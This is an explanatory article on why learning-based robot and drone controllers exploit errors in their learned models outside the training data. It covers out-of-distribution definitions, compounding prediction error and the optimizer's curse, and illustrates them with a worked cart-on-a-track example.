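# Why learning-based controllers exploit model errors outside their training data, and why this is a separate safety concern from physical safety

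## What is a learning-based controller, and what does "out of distribution" mean?

A learning-based controller is a program that uses functions fitted to recorded data to choose the actions of a physical system, such as a walking robot, a drone, or a device that regulates a patient's blood sugar. Designers usually worry about physical safety, such as the robot falling over or the drone flying into a tree. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) describes a second danger: a fitted function can be badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data, and a controller that relies on it may then issue poor or even catastrophic commands. Kang's post on the same work, *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (2022), calls this "another source of safety concern" and notes that most earlier research on safety-critical control dealt with physical safety.

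*Model exploitation* is a failure in which the controller settles on a behaviour because its model wrongly rates that behaviour above the alternatives. The term does not imply intent. Whether this is a separate danger, and how much it matters in practice, depends on details of how such controllers work, so the terms need careful definition.

### State, action and feedback

Control theory describes a system by its *state* s, the quantities that one needs at a given moment in order to predict what comes next. For a drone these might be position, velocity and tilt. The *action* a is the command that the controller sends, and the *true dynamics* f give the state one time step later:

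s' = f(s, a)

Real systems also face random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, so the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) adds a noise term to f. Kang and colleagues leave the noise out, which simplifies the argument.

A *reward* r(s, a) scores each step, and the controller's job is to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots to walk and swim, and wrote the goal as a discounted sum: the reward now, plus γ times the reward at the next step, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives nearer rewards more weight. Control engineers often state the same goal as minimising a cost.

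If engineers knew f exactly, they could work out good actions from the equations. Often they know f only partly or not at all, and the same can be true of the objective and the limits the system must stay within. Schoellig and colleagues define learning-based control as using machine learning on measured data, along with any prior knowledge, to produce a *policy* that does the task reliably within its safety constraints. A policy is a rule that maps states (or measurements, if the full state isn't observable) to actions. Control engineers would call this a feedback controller.

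A controller works through feedback. It reads the state and issues an action, the action changes the state, and the controller reads the new one. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. Because of this loop, a controller's actions help determine which inputs it receives later. In a program that labels photographs, by contrast, a wrong label on one picture has no effect on which picture arrives next.

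### What the data can supply

Designers can fit a dynamics model, a value function or a policy to data, and the controller chooses actions differently with each.

A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. The learned model, usually written f̂, approximates f. It doesn't choose actions, so a planner has to use its predictions to find good ones. The standard method is *model predictive control*, or MPC. Nagabandi and colleagues used a simple version. At each time step, their program generates random action sequences, uses the model to predict the states each would produce, and picks the sequence with the highest total predicted reward. The robot executes only the first action of that sequence, then the program observes the resulting state and plans again. With this method, a new reward function can produce new behaviour without retraining the model. Nagabandi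 and colleagues also remark that MPC compensates well for model errors. Each new plan starts from the observed state instead of the predicted one, which keeps errors from accumulating between plans but doesn't correct the model.

A controller can skip the simulation by using a *value function*. The usual form, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Given a good Q, the controller only has to find the action with the highest score, argmax Q(s, a) over all a. When there are few actions, it can compare them all, as in the Atari games with 4 to 18 valid moves that Schoellig and colleagues mention. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the program has to search. *QT-Opt* (2018) describes a robot that learned to grasp objects from camera images using a Q-function. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate actions,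 keeps those with the best scores and samples again near them. According to a follow-up paper, *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019), the original system succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects it had not seen in training, so learned controllers can cope with some novelty.

The search can also cover as few as two candidates. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an existing robot policy proposes two action sequences that differ only in the random seed used to generate them. A learned Q-function scores both, and the robot executes the higher-scoring one unchanged.

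The third option is to learn the policy itself. A learned policy takes in the state and outputs an action directly, without searching while it runs. It can learn by trial and error or by imitating an expert, as when Nagabandi and colleagues trained one to copy their own MPC controller. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the current robot versions. These include diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action sequence suited to what the cameras show, and vision-language-action models, which start from a large pretrained model of images and text and can follow a written instruction. Most output actions in chunks of several steps, partly to limit how much errors accumulate.

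Many systems combine these parts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose developers trained Q-functions, policies and dynamics models for skills such as picking, placing, pulling and pushing. Kang and colleagues tested their ideas on MPC with a learned dynamics model, which they describe as particularly sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. They hold that policies learned by imitation or by trial and error are susceptible too.

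A *world model* is, at its core, a learned dynamics model, though people use the term loosely. Hou and colleagues define it as a model that predicts the next state, or several future states, from an action and the current state or observation. Because the prediction has to depend on what the robot does, they exclude programs that only generate plausible video. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives the two most common meanings among researchers: a compact model for planning, and a video generator that takes robot actions as input.

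The compact kind usually works on a *latent* state, a short list of numbers that a network produces by compressing camera images and other sensor readings. *World Models* (2026), a general survey, gives the example of TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead in latent space before each action. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with a model that predicts the next latent state from a short history of latent states and actions. The paper also warns that reaching the goal inside the learned model does not guarantee success on the real system.

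### Training on recorded transitions

The raw material for a dynamics model is a set of *transitions*: records of a state s, the action a that the system took there, and the state s' that followed. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average squared error over N such records small:

average error = (1/N) Σ ‖ f̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) − sᵢ' ‖²

This quantity is the average squared distance between the next state the model predicts and the one that actually followed, taken over all the recorded states and actions. Kang and colleagues, Nagabandi and colleagues and the developers of the pick-and-place robot all minimise some version of it. A policy that learns by imitation has the same kind of objective, with the expert's recorded action as the target instead of the next state.

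A Q-function is trained slightly differently, because the data doesn't directly record the total future reward of an action. Training instead moves Q(s, a) towards a target made up of the reward observed at that step plus Q's own discounted estimate of the value of the best action in the next state. Training still averages the error over recorded transitions.

So the choice of what to record matters a lot. Nagabandi and colleagues gathered their first data by having the simulated robots take random actions, and they note that the resulting motions look very different from those the planner later produces. The pick-and-place robot's developers trained their dynamics models only on successful transitions, to avoid the noise that collisions bring. Those models predict held-out data to within millimetres, but this isn't evidence of how accurately they would predict a collision, because their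 training data contained none.

Some controllers keep collecting data and retraining as they work. Others learn *offline*, from a fixed dataset, often because experiments on the real machine are expensive or dangerous. The natural test of a model is then its error on records held back from training, but a low error may not be enough. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026), for example, researchers tested several dynamics models on records of human teleoperation, but they expected MPC and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to feed the models action sequences unlike any in the data. They concluded that they could not tell from the test errors which model was best, and would have to build a controller from each and compare the controllers.

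### In and out of distribution

"Unlike any in the data" needs a definition. Kang and colleagues suppose that the recorded pairs come from a probability distribution P(s, a), the *training distribution*. The density P(s, a) is high where recorded pairs lie thick and low where they are rare or absent. They then pick a level c greater than zero and define the set

D_c = {(s, a) : P(s, a) ≥ c}

A state-action pair is *in distribution* if it is inside this set and *out of distribution* if its density is below c. The definition applies to states and actions jointly, so an unusual action in a familiar state can be out of distribution.

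The user chooses the threshold c, since the data do not determine it. Kang and colleagues describe it as "the user's knob". A higher value confines the controller to better-covered pairs, which reduces its exposure to errors in the model but also its freedom to do the task.

P itself is also unknown. Engineers have only the finite sample, so they must estimate the density with another learned model. Kang and colleagues use a *flow model*, which learns a reversible transformation between a simple distribution, typically a bell curve, and the distribution of the data. They can then use that transformation to calculate the density at any point. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same family of models to estimate how likely the policy that produced the data was to take each action in a given state. The boundary of D_c is therefore also learned and has errors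 of its own.

This definition is one of several, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) say in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has not generally agreed on a precise one. They distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the population of inputs a model trained on and the population it receives in use. A model's *domain of competence* is the set of individual inputs on which one can trust its predictions. Even without a shift, a model may predict badly on a rare input because the training sample held too few similar cases. The threshold c applies to single pairs, but it tests their familiarity rather than the model's competence. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that membership of D_c does not guarantee an accurate prediction, and they adopt the condition because it is simple and already widely used.

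Distribution shift can occur because f changes, as when a delivery drone's motors wear out and the old data no longer describe it accurately. It can also occur while f stays the same, if the controller visits states and actions that the data cover thinly. Statisticians call this second form *covariate shift*, and it is enough for model exploitation to occur.

"Out of distribution" also differs from "outside the conditions the system was designed for". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but may still be unfamiliar to the model because it appears in only a handful of training images.

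### A cart on a track

For example, suppose a cart stands on a straight track. Its state s is its position in metres, and the action a is a push between −3 and 3, where the sign gives the direction. The recorded data contain only pushes of size at most 1, from positions between 0 and 3. Within this range, a push of 1 moves the cart one metre, so its next position is s' = s + a. The learned model uses the same formula for every position and push. Its average squared error on the data is zero.

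The real cart behaves differently elsewhere. A push larger than 1 spins the wheels without moving the cart. Beyond s = 3 the track is slick, so a gentle push carries the cart twice as far.

| Situation | True next position | Model's prediction | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push of size at most 1, position 0 to 3 | s + a | s + a | Yes |
| Push of size at most 1, position beyond 3 | s + 2a | s + a | No |
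| Push of size above 1, any position | s | s + a | No |

There is a wall at s = 5. Avoiding it is a physical safety constraint, which is a requirement that the system stay in states its designers have marked as safe. This constraint is defined by the track, not by the data.

Suppose the recordings cover their range evenly. Positions span 3 units and pushes span 2, so every recorded pair has density 1/6 and every other pair has density 0. Any c above 0 and up to 1/6 then gives the same set D_c, which is the first row of the table. The model is mostly wrong outside this set, but a push of 0 at s = 4 leaves the cart at 4 both in the model and in reality.

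Real data are never so even, and the choice of c then carries a hidden assumption about which coordinates to use. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that density values depend on the coordinates used to record the data. If the cart's software logged the square of the position instead, the same recordings would have ten times the density at s = 0.3 as at s = 3. A threshold between those two densities would label the far end of the recorded track out of distribution, even though the cart had been there just as often as near s = 0.3.

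## Why are learned models unreliable far from their training data?

Training measures a model's error only at the recorded states and actions, so in the cart example nothing checks the predictions for a push of 2 or a position of 4 metres. The model could predict anything for those inputs and still have zero training error.

### Many functions fit the same data

Three models of the cart match every recording exactly. The first predicts s + a everywhere. The second is the true dynamics, including spinning wheels and slick track. The third predicts s + a for gentle pushes in the first three metres and predicts that the cart returns to 0 in every other case. Minimising the training error therefore gives no reason to prefer the correct model. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't help either, because they come from the same range as the training data.

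*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats performance on out-of-distribution data as underspecified by definition, because the training objective measures error only on in-distribution data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in practice, some training procedures can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Its examples come from computer vision, medicine and language processing, not control, but engineers fit dynamics models in much the same way.

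Far from the training data, the architecture and the training procedure determine a model's predictions. For example, a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, computes a chain of straight line segments when it has one input. Training moves the joints so that the chain follows the data. Beyond the last joint, the final segment continues in a straight line forever. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin. In its experiments, this happened almost immediately.

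A straight line is a poor guess for most curves. If the target is x² and the data stop at x = 4, even a network whose last segment matched the curve's height and slope there would predict 64 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The theorem covers only ReLU networks, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that a network built from smoother units also diverged from its target on both sides of the data.

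The cart's model continues a straight line in this way, so it misses both the spinning wheels and the slick track. For a push of 3 from s = 1, it predicts that the cart will reach 4, but the wheels spin and the cart stays at 1. For a push of 0.5 from s = 3.5, it also predicts 4, but the cart slides to 4.5 on the slick track. More recordings from the first three metres would correct the first error only if they included harder pushes. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a dataset may contain many observations of a scene but few outcomes for a particular action in it.

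Collecting training data for every situation is rarely possible. According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network needs roughly ε^(−d/2) straight pieces to keep its error below ε on a curved function of d variables, and training needs data to position those pieces. For an error of 0.01, the network needs about 100 pieces with two variables and ten billion with ten.

### How errors grow over several steps

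A planner that predicts 50 steps ahead usually applies a one-step model 50 times, feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. Every prediction after the first therefore starts from a slightly wrong state.

A short calculation shows how bad this can get. Let e be the largest one-step error the model makes at any state along the real trajectory. Let L be the model's *Lipschitz constant*, which measures its sensitivity to the starting state: if two states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions for them under the same action are at most L × d apart. Write E_k for the distance between the predicted and real states after k steps. Each new step multiplies the existing gap by at most L and adds a fresh error of at most e:

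E_(k+1) ≤ L·E_k + e

The prediction starts from the true state, so E_0 = 0. Then E_1 ≤ e, E_2 ≤ e + Le, E_3 ≤ e + Le + L²e, and in general

E_k ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the last expression divides by zero, but the sum is k × e. *ATLAS* (2026) uses this argument for planning with latent states. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version for systems with random disturbances, in which L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the true system's.

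With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

| Sensitivity L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

For the cart, L = 1, because shifting the starting position shifts the predicted position by the same amount. A model that placed the cart one centimetre too far to the right at every step would be off by half a metre after 50 steps. If L were 1.1, the bound would be more than twice the distance from the start of the track to the wall.

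This bound is a worst case, reached only if every new error pushes in the same direction and the model multiplies the existing error by the full factor L at each step. Asadi and colleagues show that deterministic linear models can reach the bound, but many systems stay well below it. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on simple linear systems whose stability they could adjust, and on several simulated and real robots. In stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady value. It grew quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable systems it diverged too quickly to plot. The system's own dynamics affected the error more than the choice of network did. They also observe that the error usually levels off only after the predictions have become useless for control.

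The bound also depends on knowing e. Engineers estimate one-step error from held-out recordings, but e has to bound the error at every state the real system passes through. Suppose the cart starts at 2.5 and receives a push of 1, then a push of 0.5. The recordings cover the start and both pushes. The cart reaches 3.5, as predicted, but this is on the slick part of the track, where the second push carries it to 4.5 instead of the predicted 4. The model's error on the recordings was zero, so an e estimated from them would give a bound of zero for any number of steps.

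Compounding error has given model-based methods a bad name compared with *model-free* ones, which learn a value function or policy without predicting states. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that theory doesn't support this. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits the error in a policy's predicted total reward to

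V_max/(1 − γ) × (average one-step error)

Here V_max is an upper limit on total reward and γ is the discount factor. The term 1/(1 − γ) acts as a planning horizon, about 100 steps when γ is 0.99. According to Jiang, errors grow in proportion to this horizon for model-based planning and often in proportion to its square, 10,000 in this example, for popular model-free methods.

Jiang attributes the bad reputation to people minimising the wrong one-step error. The lemma requires the model to give nearly the right probabilities to the possible next states. Most deep-learning models are instead trained to make a single prediction and minimise its squared distance from the real outcome, so a predicted image can be close to the real one pixel by pixel and still show a situation that could never occur. Squared distance is good enough when similar states have similar values, as in many classical control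 problems. Jiang's argument is a fair defence of planning with models, but it doesn't extend to unfamiliar states. The lemma averages the error over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, and Jiang has to assume that the training data cover those pairs.

### Do world models fail where data are thin?

A video-generating world model's wrong predictions can be hard to notice because the video still looks convincing. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) call such output hallucination and hypothesize that it concentrates in regions of the state-action space that the training data cover poorly.

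To test this, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks that include walking, robot manipulation, mazes and arcade games. The recordings mix expert play, deliberately disturbed expert play, random actions, no action and human keyboard control. The 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the frames, while the 20 smallest supply 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held out 10 new ones. Every task came with its simulator, so they could collect more data wherever they wanted.

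One learned model has an encoder, a dynamics network that works on latent states, and a decoder that turns these states back into pictures. Each stage failed in a characteristic way. The encoder and decoder sometimes redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training set, before the model had predicted anything. The dynamics network sometimes produced video that looked plausible but didn't depend on the action. Longer predictions contained impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

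Hansen and Wang then looked for warning signs that require no labels or extra training. They decoded a predicted latent state into a picture, encoded the picture again, and measured how far the result was from the original state. The dynamics network produces each prediction by refining random noise in several small steps, so they also measured how much the prediction was still changing in the later steps. Finally, they repeated the prediction from different random noise and measured the spread of the results. Busy scenes raise all these numbers, so they divided each by the typical amount of motion.

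On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of roughly -0.80 with the quality of the predicted video, meaning that higher signals went with worse video. The signals were also tested on how well they separated good predictions from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.87 to 0.89 at detecting predictions that ignored the actions, and 0.92 to 0.94 at detecting predictions no better than repeating the last frame.

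These failures are therefore predictable, but the same comparison gives weaker support to the hypothesis that thin coverage causes them. Distance to the nearest training examples, a fairly direct measure of coverage, scored only 0.81 and 0.73 on the two tests. The number of training frames for the task scored 0.60 and 0.53, barely better than chance, though frame count is a crude measure because a thousand frames of the same behaviour cover very little. Scene motion alone scored 0.93 on the second test, almost as high as the best signal, so some predictions may fail because a lot is happening in the scene, however much training data there is.

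Hansen and Wang's interventions provide stronger evidence than correlations do. When they resampled the data so that every task counted equally, video quality rose by 0.88 decibels over the base model and all three warning signals fell. They also collected 50 new trajectories for each of 20 tasks, including the 10 unseen ones, and fine-tuned the model on them. These are the "real" trajectories in the paper's headline claim, meaning that they come from the simulator instead of the model. In one collection method, a planner chose the action sequences with the highest predicted values of the first warning signal and carried them out in the simulator.

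The results below are for the 10 unseen tasks, with the encoder, decoder and dynamics network all fine-tuned. Video quality is measured relative to repeating the last frame, and the control score runs from 0 to 1.

| New data | Video quality (decibels) | Control score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No action | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Guided by the warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
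| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Choosing actions at random, with no model, scored 0.118. So fifty trajectories per task were enough to make very poor video predictions useful, and control scores with guided collection were within about 10% of those with expert or human data. Each control score rests on only three episodes per task, so small differences between rows mean little.

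Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, provide independent but mixed evidence that models are less reliable where training data is sparse. They divided the workspace of a simulated block-pushing task into a grid and counted how often the recorded data placed the block in each cell. When the block started in a sparse cell, the model's predictions were worse and its planning success was about 18 percentage points lower than when it started in a dense cell, though the uncertainty interval ran from 2 to 39 points. They then raised the share of sparse-region examples in training from 27% to 44%, but this did not detectably change either of the outcomes they had specified in advance, which were prediction error for the block's position and planning success in the sparse region.

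That null result isn't decisive, because resampling can only repeat transitions that were already recorded. The sparse cells also lie mostly near the edges of the workspace, where pushing a block may be harder for other reasons. Still, Hansen and Wang go too far when they call hallucination "inherently a data coverage issue". Their experiments show that coverage is a major cause and that new data from the right region can fix much of the problem, but they don't show that coverage is the only cause. As Hansen and Wang acknowledge, the work involved one fairly small model and no physical robots.

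### Why better prediction may not give better control

In Hansen and Wang's results, fine-tuning on recordings of no action or random actions improved video quality by more than 13 decibels, but the control score fell below that of the model with no new data. The planner may be part of the reason, because it starts its search from actions suggested by a policy trained to copy recorded behaviour. If fine-tuning also taught that policy to do nothing, the search would have started from poor actions. Hansen and Wang also point out that a task involves a much narrower range of states and actions than the whole environment, so a model can improve on average without improving where the task needs it.

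Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training selects the model that best predicts the next state, but the controller needs a model that leads to high reward. They trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a simulated cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, then compared the reward the controller earned with each model to the model's *likelihood*, the probability it assigned to the recorded next states. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on recordings of expert behaviour, but they found no clear trend on data representing the full state space.

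They also took a model with which a pole-balancing controller earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to the model's last layer that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. Likelihood, the standard measure of prediction quality, therefore cannot rule out a model that leads to much worse control. The test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because an optimiser searched for this one.

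A model's average error does not show where its errors are. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that a controller may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may never encounter the errors of an inaccurate one. Some errors also matter more than others. In a task that involves fetching a key, *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compared models with different amounts of noise on relevant and irrelevant variables. Models whose total errors were within 1% of each other differed by 60 percentage points in success. One model, trained on random actions, had small errors on every variable but never predicted that the agent would pick up the key, so the agent never reached the goal.

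The mismatch persists in latent world models. Cheung and He trained their block-pushing model for five more rounds. The first round cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Error kept falling after that, but its correlation with planning success across fifteen checkpoints was −0.010. Their tests couldn't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points, so they could have missed a small benefit. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a navigation task in which, of three checkpoints, the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long-range planning, although the checkpoints also differed in how much history they used.

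Prediction error still matters for control. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) reports experiments with a factor that scales a model's response. Halving this factor increased the five-step error in one setting and still improved control, but reducing it to zero increased the error and worsened control in all nine settings. A model that predicts very badly is usually bad for control too, but among reasonably good models, test error is a weak guide to which will control best.

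### Exceptions on both sides of the boundary

A model can also be wrong about familiar inputs. Rocha and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on samples of x² between −1 and 4, and its error within that range still reached 0.27. The network approximates the curve with straight segments, so adding more segments reduces the error but can't eliminate it. A model can also miss rare events. The key-fetching model had a low average error, but it missed the one transition that the task depended on.

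Learned models are sometimes accurate on unfamiliar inputs. ReLU networks extrapolate linearly, so they can predict well outside their training data when the true function is also linear and the training data are varied enough. This may explain a result that surprised Lambert and colleagues in their 2022 experiments on compounding error. In their linear test systems, one-step error did not get worse later in the trajectories, where the data were thinner. If the track beyond 3 metres had gripped as well as the rest, the cart's model would have predicted the effect of gentle pushes there correctly too, from the same recordings.

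## Why does optimisation steer a controller towards its model's errors?

A planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best prediction. An action can have the best prediction because it is good or because the model overrates it, so this choice favours overrated actions. This happens even if the model underrates actions as often as it overrates them. As a result, rare model errors can cause failures more often than they would if the controller met them only by chance.

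### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It shows that decision makers who follow these recommendations will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

The proof is short. Let μᵢ be the true value of plan i and Vᵢ its estimate. The planner picks the plan w with the highest estimate, while the best plan in reality is b. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the argument in one line:

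V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than w. The final term averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased. The first term is the amount by which the planner overrates its choice, so this amount must average zero or more.

Suppose N plans are equally good and their estimates have independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is then the largest of N random draws.

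| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Even when a robot chooses between only two candidate action sequences, its learned Q-function will therefore tend to overestimate the value of the one it chooses. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, but at a diminishing rate.

Overestimation is worst when plans are equally good, because their estimates then differ only through their errors. With three equally good plans, the average overestimate is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are −1, 0 and 1, and to 0.07 when they are −3, 0 and 3. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). Their original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so as the true values spread out, overestimation falls more slowly than it first appeared.

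Overestimating a plan's value doesn't always reduce the reward. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes the overestimate of the winning option from *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best option. If all the plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing, however much it overrates its choice. In the example with values of −1, 0 and 1, it fails to pick the best plan 27% of the time. The controller loses reward when the errors are large compared with the real differences between plans.

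The table's figures also depend on errors being independent, which is doubtful for a learned model. One network evaluates every plan, and it will usually make similar errors on similar plans. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with an analyst who chooses between two equally good options by picking the one with the higher estimate. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overestimated on average. If the errors always match, the chosen option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average error is zero. A thousand nearly identical plans therefore give a planner far fewer than a thousand independent chances to find an overestimate.

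### Larger errors win more often

So far, every estimate has had errors of the same typical size. A learned dynamics model usually has larger errors away from its data. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, express this with a bound. Let eᵢ be the model's error at recorded pair i, let dᵢ be the distance from that pair to a new state and action, and let L limit how fast the error can change with distance. Then

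error at the new pair ≤ the smallest value of (L × dᵢ + eᵢ) over all recorded pairs

This bound keeps the error small near the data, but far away it allows a large error without implying one. The bound also requires a finite L, which doesn't exist for the cart because its model's error jumps from zero to more than a metre as soon as a push exceeds 1.

When a model's errors are larger for some plans than for others, they strongly affect which plan the planner picks. For example, a planner might compare 100 equally good plans, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 90 familiar plans and 1 for the 10 unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest estimate among the familiar plans is about 0.25 too high, and the highest among the unfamiliar plans is 1.54 too high. The planner picks one of the 10 unfamiliar plans more than 99% of the time.

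Now suppose every unfamiliar plan is actually worse than the familiar ones by 1. The planner still picks an unfamiliar plan about two-thirds of the time, and loses 1 each time it does. The model's errors average zero on every plan in this example, so this can happen even when the model doesn't overrate plans on average.

A model's underestimates don't offset its overestimates. If the model underrates an unfamiliar plan, the planner rejects it and the robot at worst misses an opportunity, but the robot carries out a plan that the model overrates. Chou and colleagues write that a planner "can and will exploit errors in the learned dynamics", producing trajectories that the real system cannot follow.

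Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose plans have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2 for a familiar plan would shrink only to 1.98, while the same estimate for an unfamiliar plan would shrink to 1. Smith and Winkler show that this removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities come from. Using the remedy in a controller would require knowing how large its model's errors are in places where there is no data to measure them.

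### Planning as a search for adversarial inputs

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a neural network fail. A common way to produce one is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker keeps the network fixed, calculates how changing each number in the input would affect the network's error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that increases the error.

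A gradient-based planner does a very similar calculation. It keeps the model fixed, calculates how the predicted reward would change with each action, and shifts the actions to increase that reward. Its objective differs from an attacker's, because the planner can raise the predicted reward by finding better actions as well as by finding errors. The gradient alone doesn't show which has happened. Most attackers also have to keep their alterations small, whereas the planner can change its actions by any amount within their limits.

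*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains a world model using the fast gradient sign method, a technique from research on adversarial attacks. For each recorded state and action, the method looks for a small change that most increases the model's prediction error, and the model then trains on the altered examples. In the paper's experiments, this smoothed the objective that the planner optimises, which made planning more stable.

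*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the planner instead. Its planner adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as the actions, and a model can be oversensitive to tiny changes in those states. The planner therefore ignores the gradient with respect to the states that go into the model. It still follows the gradient with respect to the actions, which can also lead it to the model's errors.

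A planner can find model errors without using gradients. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports adversarial plans from two sampling-based methods. One is the cross-entropy method, which the grasping robot used to search its Q-function. The other, MPPI, averages sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those predicted to do better. Clipping the actions removed only some of the adversarial plans.

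The search can also happen during training. Many developers train a policy on simulated experience from a learned model, adjusting the policy's parameters to increase the predicted reward. The finished policy runs without a planner, but training has selected for behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. *RENEW* (2026) calls this the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that it can lead to catastrophic failures.

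### The cart that never leaves the start

Suppose the cart starts at s = 0 and its target is s = 3. After each step it receives a reward equal to minus its distance from the target, so the best possible total is zero. The planner looks three steps ahead. Here are three of the plans it could consider:

| Pushes | Predicted total reward | True total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0 | −9 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −1 | −7 |
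| 1, 1, 1 | −3 | −3 |

The planner picks the first plan because the model predicts that a push of 3 will take the cart straight to the target. The wheels spin and the cart stays at 0. The planner observes this and plans again, but the state and the model are unchanged, so it picks a push of 3 every time and the cart never moves. Three pushes of 1 would have taken the cart to the target, and the model predicts their effects perfectly.

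Considering more candidate actions makes this worse. Imagine a simpler planner that looks one step ahead and draws its candidate pushes at random between −3 and 3, where a useful push is between 0 and 1. With one candidate, it has a 17% chance of making a useful push. With ten, it chooses the largest, and the chance falls to 1.6%. With a hundred, the cart will almost never move forward.

Replanning does correct many other errors. Suppose that a push of a really moves the cart by k × a, while the model still predicts a. From a distance d, the planner chooses a push of d, and the remaining distance is

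(1 − k) × d

If k is 0.9, each step removes 90% of the remaining distance, and the cart soon gets as close to the target as needed. It also converges for any other k strictly between 0 and 2, though it may do so more slowly or overshoot along the way. So the model can be wrong by a large factor and feedback will still bring the cart to its target.

The cart's two errors fall outside this range. When the wheels spin, k = 0, so the whole distance remains. On the slick track, k = 2. If the cart is at 3.5 and its target is 4, it slides to 4.5, and the planner's correction sends it back to 3.5. The cart repeats this for as long as the planner runs.

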